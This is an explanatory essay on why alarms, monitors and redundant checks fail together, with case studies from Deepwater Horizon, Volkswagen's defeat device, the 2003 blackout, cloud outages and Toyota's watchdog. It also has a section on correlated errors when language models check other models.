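WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that Williams believed a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion. An earlier alarm would have told the drilling crew little, since they were already fighting the blowout. It might have been more useful to four of the dead, who were last seen in a pump room, but no evidence establishes that they would have had time to escape. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) attributes the accident to the loss of control over the well, says that events left little time to respond, and does not list the alarms among the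 causes. The Marshall Islands had registered the rig and faced criticism for its own oversight, so it was not neutral, but its point about time fits the Coast Guard's chronology. The official record is decent evidence that the crew silenced detectors to let people sleep, but it only weakly supports the claim that anyone died as a result.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

False alarms played no part in the Volkswagen case. Before a carmaker can sell a diesel model in the United States, the model has to pass a laboratory test of its exhaust. The car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure what comes out of the tailpipe. Volkswagen's engine software could recognize this test. According to the notice of violation that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed,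 the air pressure and the time the engine had been running. In outline:

```
if looks_like_test:
    clean_exhaust_fully()
else:
    clean_exhaust_partly()
```

US law calls such software a defeat device. The cars passed the regulators' laboratory tests because only the upper branch ran there. Cars also carry a diagnostic system that stores a fault code and lights a dashboard lamp when the emission controls break down. That system detected no fault on the road because the parts were working as programmed. Volkswagen controlled both the software that ran the emission controls and the diagnostic system that checked them.

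The discovery came by accident from a study of how European diesel cars sold in the United States performed in everyday driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned the study from engineers at West Virginia University, who proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recall.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. The team first scanned three diesel cars for fault codes and found none, although each car had covered at least 3,000 miles, which gave its diagnostic system plenty of time to detect a problem. They then put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five Californian routes that included highways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car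 nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

The results below are for nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that diesel engines produce in large amounts. The university later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

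| Car | On the five routes | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times the limit | about half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times the limit | under 40% of the limit |
| C | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | not tested |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometer on the road as on the rollers. A cold engine could not explain the gap, because the road tests began with warm engines and cold ones normally emit more. A faulty instrument is also unlikely, because the team compared the portable equipment with the laboratory's own, and the same method gave acceptable readings for car C on most routes. Steep hills explain some of the excess, since car B stayed within the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control, but both Volkswagens also exceeded the limit in ordinary city driving.

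Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and confined their conclusions to those three. They found that two measurements of the same cars contradicted each other, but they did not accuse anyone of cheating, and the exhaust measurements could not have shown a motive. Someone with more power had to demand an explanation. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, said the Air Resources Board "carried the torch". According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that helped only a little. It admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

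The road tests were independent because Volkswagen controlled neither the instruments nor the route. Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would have produced the same clean result.

### When silencing an alarm is legitimate

Banning the silencing of alarms would be a mistake, because a sensor under repair can produce hundreds of meaningless signals and one burst pipe can set off dozens of alarms for the same event. Refineries and chemical plants have therefore developed rules for suppression. The two main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 suggests that an operator can normally cope with an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, which is fewer than a single bed produced in the San Francisco study.

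ISA-18.2 starts from the definition of an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. If nobody needs to do anything, the signal belongs in a log or on a display. For alarms that do meet the definition, the standard sets different conditions depending on who silences them and why:

| Form of suppression | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving by an operator | A faulty sensor keeps triggering | Only authorized users can do it, the alarm appears on a list of shelved alarms, and it returns when a time limit expires |
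| Suppression by design | A low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has stopped deliberately | Engineers define and document the logic in advance, and operators can see what it has suppressed |
| Removal from service | A detector awaiting repair | Someone authorizes and records it, and the plant considers a substitute safeguard |

Suppression by design uses an upstream rule, like the one that silenced Air France 447's stall warning, so it needs the same scrutiny. Without the visible list, the next shift might think an alarm is quiet because the plant is normal, when an operator has switched it off. Nuclear regulators have similar rules for displaying bypassed safety equipment.

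The Deepwater Horizon met some of these conditions. By Williams's account, the managers had approved the inhibition, and he could see it on a monitor. But it had no effective time limit, since it was still in place about a year after he found it. The same crew had overridden an automatic safety shutdown on a control panel, and a colleague told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years". Authorization is a weak safeguard if the person who grants it also prefers the alarm off. An expiry date at least makes that person decide again.

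There is little evidence that these rules prevent accidents. Serious accidents are too rare for a single plant to show a difference, so plants tend to count alarms instead. That count is a poor test on its own, because muting every alarm would reduce it to zero. A proper test would also count the real faults that suppression hid.

The hospital data allow a rough version of such a test. In one cardiac unit, monitors raised 6,196 alarms about a change in the heart trace that can indicate a poor blood supply. The change has to last at least a minute to count as a sign of that condition, and 91% of the alarms ended sooner. A one-minute delay would have removed those alarms without hiding any episode that met the criterion. A delay is riskier for ventricular tachycardia. Waiting 30 seconds would have silenced 93% of the 168 real episodes, but the 12 that lasted longer were all life-threatening,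 and help for those patients would have started half a minute late. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for alarms about the heart trace and vital signs. These figures are calculated from past records, and a hospital would still need to try the new settings on its wards.

The monitors in that study also had a sensible safeguard against hidden suppression. When interference was so bad that a monitor stopped checking the heart's rhythm, the monitor sounded a continuous foghorn tone, and neither the nurses nor the hospital could change that setting.

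Rules of this kind depend on whoever silences an alarm to admit it. US emissions law allows a carmaker to weaken the exhaust controls in some situations, such as to protect the engine from damage, if it discloses and justifies this when applying for approval. Volkswagen left its software out of the application. Since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass an additional test on public roads, using portable instruments like those the West Virginia team used.

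## Reporters that fail together with the system

A report can fail to arrive even though no setting blocks it and nobody has muted it, because the event that caused the fault also stopped the reporter. Suppose the administrator moves her checking script to a second machine. Every morning it looks for the night's copy and emails her if there isn't one. The two machines may still have a good deal in common:

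| Shared part | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A fuse blows in the rack | No copy and no email |
| Network | The switch that connects both machines fails | The copy can't arrive and the email can't leave |
| Processor | Both "machines" are virtual ones on a single computer, which overheats | Both stop |
| Software | Both install the same faulty update overnight | Both crash on restart |
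| Credentials | Both log on with one account, and its password expires | The backup can't read the database and the script can't reach the mail server |
| Data | Both read the same list of databases, and somebody forgets to add a new one | Nothing copies the new database and nothing misses it |
| Assumptions | Both count any file with tonight's date as a copy | An empty file passes |

In the first five rows, the script stops or loses contact, and a missing heartbeat would reveal the failure. In the last two, the script runs normally but finds nothing wrong, so its heartbeat would still arrive on time every morning. These two causes are also the hardest to spot in advance. A shared power supply can be found by tracing a cable, but to find a shared assumption, someone has to read both programs and identify the assumptions in each.

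### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, a power cut spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and Ontario, affecting an area with about 50 million people. Some places in the United States had no electricity for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the events almost minute by minute, including an alarm failure at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron.

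FirstEnergy's operators relied on a program that sounded an alarm and wrote a log entry whenever important equipment changed state or passed a limit. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14.

| Time | Event | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | No sign of it |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP, a neighboring utility, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm |
| 14:32 | AEP phones about the line | Operators have no record of the event |
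| 14:41 | The main server fails and the backup server takes over | An automatic page goes to the IT staff only |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Another page goes to the IT staff only |
| 15:05 | First major line lost | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server | Alarms still dead |
| 15:32 | Second major line lost | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good | No alarm |
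| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the computers are not updating | First recorded recognition of the problem |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line fails and the blackout spreads | |

The alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and unprocessed data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the system automatically moved its programs to the backup server, including the alarm program in its stalled state. The backup failed 13 minutes later. A spare server protects against hardware failure, but this fault was in the software that both servers ran.

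After the restart at 15:08, the diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running. The IT staff took this to mean that the alarms worked, so they did not check with the operators. The paper charts in the control room were also misleading, because they kept scrolling while the servers were down and the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. There is no indication that anyone noticed.

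The operators did get warnings by phone. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm that the shared line had tripped, the operator replied that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. Because of that reply, AEP dismissed the correct reading from its own equipment as a "fluke" a minute later. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes at 15:35, and the operators began to suspect a problem, but on somebody else's system.

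GE Energy, which made the software, took about eight weeks to find the cause, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*. It was a *race condition*, an error whose effect depends on the timing of two processes that use the same data. Two processes got write access to the same data structure at once and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, so GE's engineers had to slow the system down to reproduce it. A GE manager said the software had run for more than three million hours without the bug appearing.

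MISO, which coordinated the region's grid, could have noticed the trouble because it received accurate data from FirstEnergy all afternoon. Its alarms showed that circuit breakers had opened, but its staff missed them, partly because they had to look up separately which line each breaker belonged to. MISO also had a program that estimated the state of the whole network every five minutes. The investigators' interim account, *How and Why the Blackout Began*, reports that an analyst turned off the program's automatic trigger to fix a problem, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. A colleague discovered this at about 14:40, but the program then lacked the status of another failed line and gave no full answer until 15:41.

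The alarm failure alone does not explain the blackout. The Task Force names four groups of causes: FirstEnergy did not understand how vulnerable its system was to falling voltage, its operators did not know what was happening, it let trees grow into its power lines, and the organizations that oversaw the grid gave it too little help. The second group includes the failed alarms, the lack of a fallback display, and the lack of a procedure for testing the alarms after a repair. The three lines in the table failed at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings because each touched a tree, which no alarm could have prevented. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability body, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions of people and organizations.

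Working alarms would have alerted the operators to the first lost line 36 minutes before the third one failed. The Task Force's modeling suggests that cutting off enough customers around Cleveland and Akron in that time would have saved the Sammis-Star line. But the operators would have had to decide quickly, and FirstEnergy had not prepared them for such an emergency. The alarm failure probably removed the best chance of stopping the blackout, though the operators might not have acted even with working alarms.

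### Status pages that go down with the service

Cloud companies publish status pages to tell customers when something is broken. On 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) mistyped a command and removed too many servers from S3, which stores files for other companies. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the command ran at 9:37 a.m. and S3 recovered fully at 1:54 p.m. For the first two hours, AWS could not change the status of individual services on its dashboard because the program for editing it depended on S3. Staff posted on Twitter and put a banner on the page instead. AWS then changed the editing program to run in several regions.

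Google had a similar problem on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page kept by one of Google's customers, reprints Google's incident report. Two weeks before the failure, Google had added a feature to the program that checks whether each request to its services is allowed. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone entered a policy with blank fields. The policy spread around the world within seconds, and the new code crashed everywhere because it could not handle the blanks.

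Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Its customers waited about an hour for the first official notice, because the outage had also taken down the status page. Some also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, which left them, in Google's words, "without a signal of the incident". Google had detected the failure, but the same failure disrupted the channels for reporting it to customers. Ventrata posted a first notice to its own customers 42 minutes after the crashes began, apparently before Google did. Google has promised to keep its monitoring and communications running when Google Cloud is down.

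A status page can stop updating without misleading the engineers who do the repairs, so shared dependencies are more dangerous when they affect the tools those engineers use. In its report on a December 2021 outage, AWS (2021) explains that its monitoring, authorization and internal DNS all run on one internal network. A fault on that network can therefore disable the monitoring that would reveal it and lock out the engineers who would fix it. Monitoring software can also cause outages.

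### Two controllers and one wrong assumption

Google Cloud (2026) describes a more instructive case, in which the power sources and controllers at a British data center all failed together on 20 October 2026. The data center had two separate grid feeds, A and B, batteries that could supply power for about five minutes, and a bank of diesel generators. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, monitored the feeds and were supposed to start the generators if the power failed.

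Staff had opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs, so feed A was carrying the whole building. At 6:53 a.m. an underground cable outside the building failed and feed A went dead. The sensor for feed B was on the grid's side of the open breaker, where there was still voltage, although none of it could reach the building. In outline, the controllers' rule was:

```
start_generators = not (voltage_A or voltage_B)
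```

Both controllers ran this logic and read the same sensors, so both treated the supply as healthy. The generators never got a signal to start, and the batteries ran out at about 7:00. The staff on site had tried to switch the load to another source by remote control, but the controllers blocked that too because of the same reading. The main disruption lasted about six hours.

Google has since changed the rule to check the breakers as well:

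```
feed_A_ok = voltage_A and breaker_A_closed
feed_B_ok = voltage_B and breaker_B_closed
start_generators = not (feed_A_ok or feed_B_ok)
```

The second controller would have helped if the first had burned out, but it could not correct the first one's error because both were built on the assumption that voltage at the sensor meant voltage in the building. This was true while both breakers were closed. It became false only during the repair, when the building had also lost its spare feed. A generator test on 14 October had revealed the problem that led to the repair. Google's plan now includes tests in which staff cut the active feed and check whether the generators start by themselves.

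In another failure that morning, separation had lapsed without anyone noticing. Apigee X, a Google product that manages traffic between programs, keeps three copies of its data in three zones so it can survive losing one. A scheduling error had put two of the copies in the zone that lost power. The remaining copy was not a majority, and the product returned errors for more than seven hours. Google now has an alert for copies that end up in the same zone.

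### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers use the *beta-factor model* to calculate how much common causes matter. Let *p* be the chance that a channel fails on demand, meaning on an occasion when it has to work. The model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that strike both channels at once, and that the rest strike each channel separately. Then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

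The first term covers the shared causes and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.001:

| β | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 100% (no better than one channel) | 1,000 |

With β at 5%, the shared term contributes 50 of the 51 joint failures, and the pair fails together about fifty times as often as it would if the channels were independent. A third channel of the same kind would prevent only the one failure that has no shared cause, since a shared cause in this model disables every channel. Making each channel ten times as reliable would cut joint failures by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred if the channels were fully independent. Halving β reduces joint failures nearly as much as halving *p*, and may well be cheaper.

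Common causes make much less difference when the individual channels are poor. The two reporters in the earlier silence calculation each missed 9.75% of faults. If they fail independently, both miss a fault 0.95% of the time, and with β at 5% this rises only to about 1.3%. Common causes therefore matter most when the channels are good, which is also when people are most likely to rely on multiplying small miss rates together.

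For a system and its own reporter, the corresponding fraction is the share of the system's faults that also disable the reporter. The chance that the reporter is off when a fault occurs, *q*, is at least as large as this share.

The weak point of the model is the value of β, which is hard to estimate precisely. The direct method is to count shared failures. If a plant's records contain 100 failures of a channel and five of them also disabled the other channel, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 11%. For one shared failure out of 20, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The person counting also has to decide whether two failures in the same week had one cause or two. Many plants have too few failures to use this method, so they use figures from other plants, which have different equipment and maintenance crews.

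The alternative is a checklist, such as the one in IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics. It awards points for things like separate cables, different designs, simple equipment and well-trained staff, and converts the total to a β between 0.5% and 10%. A checklist is useful because it makes engineers look for shared parts, but the resulting β is still a judgment, and it describes the plant on the day of the assessment. Before somebody opened a breaker, the British data center would probably have scored well for its two feeds.

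A long record without trouble can still be consistent with a failure rate that matters. GE's three million clean hours are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one failure per million hours. At that rate, one of the more than 100 utilities using the software would have hit the bug about once a year. By the same arithmetic, showing with 95% confidence that two channels fail together no more than once in a million demands takes about three million demands without a joint failure, or more than 8,000 years for a nightly backup. Butler and Finelli make the general point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of software fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical systems need.

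### Independently written programs

Designers usually guard against shared software faults by giving the second channel a different design. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. With only two versions, the system can instead react to any disagreement. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed, and the Airbus A310 disconnected its flap control if two programs did.

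*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether an object was a threat that called for an interceptor missile. After every program had passed a 200-case acceptance test, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

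Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence hypothesis at the 99% confidence level.

Their later figures show the size of this effect. A single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. A group of three, counted as failing when at least two of its members did, failed on 0.004%, which made it about 18 times better than a single version. Had the failures been independent, the groups would have failed on no more than about 0.00015% of inputs, so the actual rate was at least 27 times higher than predicted. In the beta-factor model, this puts β somewhere between 2% and 6%, even though the people who wrote the versions had never discussed the task with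 each other.

Knight and Leveson had expected something like this, because people tend to have trouble with the same parts of a hard problem. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked what had been difficult. Later work on the same programs traced most of the joint failures to a few categories of fault, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Some of the faults were different and in unrelated parts of the code, yet still caused failures on the same inputs.

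The results drew strong objections, mainly from Algirdas Avižienis and his former students. Avižienis was a leading advocate of the method and first author of the fault taxonomy mentioned earlier. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the work a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers" and said 200 acceptance tests were too few. They argued that a disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

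Knight and Leveson reply that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' studies that published a failure rate. They also point out that the critics had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures coincided. The best evidence for their position comes from a NASA study in which one of the critics took part. It used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected independence. But the dependence seems to have been milder. Single versions failed on 0.6% of inputs and groups of three on 0.02%, about twice the rate expected if failures were independent. This comparison rests on rounded figures, but it is compatible with the critics' view that method matters.

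One of their objections is especially relevant to fault reporting. They argue that a group of programs gives a wrong answer only if a majority makes the *same* error, because different wrong answers reveal that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson answer that a program that gives no usable result has also failed. They are right about a program that has to keep an aircraft flying, but the objection has more force for an alarm, since a disagreement is itself a useful warning. Still, it doesn't help with a yes-or-no question such as "is there a fault?", where two wrong answers are always identical.

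So a different design is worth having, as long as the failure rates aren't multiplied as if the designs were independent. Writing a

separate program also doesn't protect against mistakes in the specification, since every team works from it. If the specification for the British data center had called for voltage sensors on the grid's side of the breakers, controllers built by two separate teams would have missed the same faults.

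### Language models that check other models

Companies now use language models to grade, review and monitor the output of other language models. As with the two backup machines, the benefit depends on whether the checker fails on the same cases as the model it checks. Suppose one model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a second model that reviews them misses 10% of errors in general. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the first model's mistakes, 1% of all answers are wrong and pass the review. If the reviewer misses half of the first model's errors, the figure is 5%, even though it still misses only 10% of errors in general.

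*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This avoids counting two good models as similar merely because both are usually right. With four options, models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study finds that errors are correlated, more strongly between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The correlation is also higher among more accurate models, so choosing a rival company's best model as the checker may gain less independence than one would hope. The paper acknowledges that agreement does not always indicate a shared flaw, since good models may choose the same wrong answer because it is closer to the truth than the others.

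Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative, for grading. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with human raters. When a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong, the language models repeated nearly all of its errors, even at higher effort settings. A decision model from a second vendor made correlated errors in six of seven tests that used graded scales. The study doesn't establish why, but the judges may share tendencies from training, or they may all apply the grading rules too literally. The human raters also disagreed with each other on some items, so some of the apparent shared errors could be noise in the human grades.

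Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* equally good judges is only as precise as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent judges, and no number of them is worth more than two. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise notes that extra judges help less than their number suggests. It also warns about methods that estimate error rates from the agreement between models when nobody knows the right answers. Such methods typically assume independent errors, and they break down when models share them. Advocates of writing programs in pairs made the same assumption in the 1980s when they proposed to test two versions against each other and accept any output on which both agreed.

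Whether AI-written programs fail independently is a separate question, and it matters now that a company can generate ten versions of a program in an afternoon. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that earlier studies measured whether generated programs were correct and how different their code looked, neither of which shows whether the programs fail on the same inputs. It proposes running the versions on common inputs and counting the joint failures, much as Knight and Leveson did.

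Some checks avoid the problem by not relying on a second opinion. If a model asserts both a claim and its negation, one of them must be wrong, so a reviewer can catch the error without knowing which one. A model that is consistently wrong will pass this test, and catching it requires evidence from outside the models, such as whether a backup file exists.

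## Detecting a dead reporter: heartbeats, watchdogs and test faults

A dead script and a good backup both leave the administrator's inbox empty. She can distinguish them by having the script send a short message to another company's monitoring service when it finishes its morning check. If the service has received nothing by 8 a.m., it emails her. This is safer than having the script email her every morning, because after a month of identical messages she might well not notice a missing one.

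The short message is a heartbeat, and an alarm goes off when it stops. Without the heartbeat, *q* was 100% when the script's own machine crashed. Now the same crash stops the heartbeat, which triggers the alarm.

If the monitoring service fails, a later crash of the script's machine would go unreported. To catch this, the script can check each morning that the service accepted its message, and email the administrator directly if it didn't. The script and the service then monitor each other, although both still depend on her mail provider.

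### How long to wait before raising the alarm

A daily heartbeat is enough for a nightly backup. Systems that have to react within seconds send beats far more often, and the network will sometimes lose one. Suppose a server sends a beat every 10 seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. The listener counts a beat as missed if it hasn't arrived by the time the next one is due, and raises the alarm after three misses in a row. The alarm then comes 30 seconds after the server dies if it died just before sending a beat, and 40 seconds after if it had just sent one.

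A false alarm occurs when the network happens to lose three beats in a row. If *p* is the share of beats lost and *k* the number of misses that triggers the alarm, the average number of beats until a false alarm is

(1 − pᵏ) / [(1 − p)pᵏ]

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 3, the listener raises a false alarm about once every 1.01 million beats, or 117 days.

| Misses before the alarm | Time to detect a crash | Average time between false alarms |
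|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 20 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 20 to 30 seconds | 28 hours |
| 3 | 30 to 40 seconds | 117 days |
| 4 | 40 to 50 seconds | 32 years |

Raising the limit by one miss delays detection by ten seconds and makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer. The right limit depends partly on how many machines the listener watches. With 1,000 servers, a limit of three misses produces a false alarm about every three hours, and a limit of four produces one about every 12 days.

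The formula assumes that the network loses each beat independently. On that assumption, sending beats faster allows quicker detection with fewer false alarms. A server that sends one every second, with an alarm after five misses, would have its crashes detected within six seconds and cause a false alarm once in 320 years. But networks often lose messages in bursts, for instance when a link is congested. Suppose the network still loses 1% of beats overall, but each loss has a 50% chance of being followed by another. With a beat every 10 seconds, three misses in a row then occur about every two hours instead of every four months, and waiting for a fourth only halves the number of false alarms. Beats sent a second apart are even more likely to fall into the same burst. Because the burst is a common cause of the misses, their individual probabilities can't simply be multiplied, much as in the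 beta-factor model.

### Why a slow program looks like a dead one

No waiting time rules out false alarms completely unless something limits how slow a healthy program can be. In an *asynchronous* system, which has no such limit, a message may take any amount of time to arrive and a program may pause for any length of time between two steps. A listener that gives up after 40 seconds cannot, at that moment, tell a dead program from a healthy one whose message takes 41 seconds. Any longer limit has the same problem, and a listener that never gives up never detects a crash. Goren and Moses could draw firm conclusions from silence because they assumed a known maximum delay.

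This uncertainty can also prevent a group of programs from agreeing on something, such as which of them is in charge. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic method can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous system if even one program may crash. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, trace this result to the difficulty of telling a crashed program from one that is "very slow".

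They then worked out how much information about crashes would make agreement possible. They gave each program a *failure detector*, a component that lists the programs it suspects have crashed, and which can be wrong. Two properties describe how good a detector is. *Completeness*, used here in a different sense from the completeness of a log, means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed program. *Accuracy* limits its mistakes about healthy programs.

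Chandra and Toueg proved that programs can agree on a decision using a poor failure detector, as long as a majority of them never crash. From some moment on, each crashed program must be permanently suspected by at least one healthy program, and there must be at least one healthy program that no other healthy program suspects. The detectors may wrongly suspect the remaining healthy programs forever. If the detectors don't meet these conditions, the programs may never reach a decision, but they will not reach contradictory ones.

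A detector this weak would make agreement possible, but agreement is impossible in an asynchronous system, so no program can provide such a detector there. The usual substitute is a time limit that the listener extends whenever a program it suspected turns out to be alive. In an asynchronous system, the listener could keep suspecting live programs indefinitely. In many real systems, delays eventually stay within some range, and the false suspicions stop for long enough to get the work done. Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* therefore describe the detectors in most systems as an "abstraction of time".

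Given this theory, the main question for the designer of a fault channel is what harm a false suspicion will do, rather than how to avoid one. An email about a server that is only slow wastes a minute of the administrator's time. If a standby server takes over from a slow one, both may write to the same database and damage it. Chandra and Toueg mention that the Isis system avoided the problem by forcing any falsely suspected program to crash, which made the suspicion true. This is drastic, but it leaves no disagreement about which programs are running.

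### Watchdogs and the part that survives

A watchdog applies the same idea inside a single machine. It is often a hardware timer that counts down and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the timer before it runs out, so the computer restarts only if the software stops.

The standard mistake is to reset the timer from a part of the software that survives when the important part dies. Most small computers have a clock that interrupts the processor many times a second and makes it run a short routine. That routine is a convenient place for the reset:

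```
at every clock tick:
    reset_watchdog()
```

The clock goes on ticking whatever happens to the rest of the software, so this watchdog detects little more than a complete halt. A better version makes each task check in first:

```
at every clock tick:
    if every task has checked in:
        clear_all_check_ins()
        reset_watchdog()
```

Now the timer runs out if any task dies. The trade article *Toyota's killer firmware* recommends this design for any system that runs several tasks, and contrasts it with a car's software.

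### The dispute over Toyota's watchdog

The car was the 2005 Toyota Camry, in which a computer reads the accelerator pedal and decides how far to open the throttle. In 2007 a Camry suddenly accelerated and crashed in Oklahoma, seriously injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing Barbara Schwarz. In October 2013 a jury found Toyota liable, awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's family, and decided that the company had acted with "reckless disregard" for the rights of others, according to an Associated Press report reproduced in *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability* (Bagnara, 2021).

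Michael Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, a set of slides for the jury, presents the software evidence against Toyota. Barr and his team had studied the source code for about 18 months. The car's main processor ran 24 tasks, and the watchdog's reset came from a clock-tick routine of the kind described above. Barr lists what happened when each task died, based on the code and on tests in real cars:

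| Result when one task died | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The watchdog restarted the computer | 1 |
| The engine stalled | 4 |
| A safeguard acted, but only after the driver moved the accelerator or brake | 4 |
| Nothing detected the death in at least one test | 15 |

One task, called Task X in the slides, calculated the throttle opening, ran all five of the car's fail-safe modes, and was needed for most of the fault codes that a mechanic would read afterwards. A failure of that task could therefore also disable the fail-safes and prevent most fault codes from being recorded. In one test, a car with a set speed of 68 mph went past 90 mph after Task X died, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

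In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), another expert witness, Philip Koopman, objects more generally that the fail-safes ran on the same processors as the calculations they were checking, and that a computer that has made one mistake can't be relied on to catch it. He calls for two separate computers, each with its own sensors, that compare their readings and shut down if they disagree. Koopman had never seen the source code and relied on summaries by Barr's team and by NASA.

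NASA's conclusion was much more favorable to Toyota. The US road safety regulator had asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration, and they reported their findings in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). The US Department of Transportation quotes one of the engineers, Michael Kirsch, as saying that NASA "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The two agencies confirmed only two mechanical causes, sticking and trapped pedals. However, The Legal Examiner, a law firm's blog, quotes the engineers as saying it is "not realistic to prove" that the throttle system can't cause unintended acceleration.

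Barr argues that NASA was working from wrong information. According to his slides, NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but it could not. NASA also believed that a critical area of memory was at most 41% full, while Barr calculated 94%. In a reply reprinted in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he writes that NASA had merely been unable to find the specific defects and adds, "We did." He is more cautious in his slides, where he concedes that he cannot identify with certainty which defects caused the Oklahoma crash and calls the undetected death of Task X "more likely than not".

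That explanation also requires that Bookout was already pressing the brake when Task X died and never fully released it afterwards. A second chip in the car would cut the throttle if the driver changed the position of the brake pedal after the task had died. Barr replies that many drivers who pump the brakes don't release them fully. This is possible, but there is no record of how she used the pedal.

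The criticism of the watchdog is better supported than the explanation of the crash. It rests on the code and on repeatable tests, and according to Barr, Toyota's expert never rebutted it. It is also compatible with NASA's finding, since a watchdog can be badly designed even in a car whose tasks never die. The verdict decided liability on the civil standard of proof, but it did not establish what happened inside the computer. Barr complains that the software left no evidence, because the engine ran normally after a restart and no log had recorded an error. Without a log, Toyota's defense that investigators found no fault is weaker, but Barr also can't show that one occurred.

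### Systems that are alive but not working

Even a perfect watchdog can miss a program that checks in on time but fails at its job, because it acts only when the check-ins stop. ZooKeeper, which keeps shared settings for large groups of servers, has a simple health check in which an operator sends the command "ruok" ("are you OK?") and it answers "imok". *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) starts from an incident in which ZooKeeper kept giving this answer for more than ten minutes while reads worked but every write timed out. The health check kept succeeding because it did not depend on the part of the program that was stuck.

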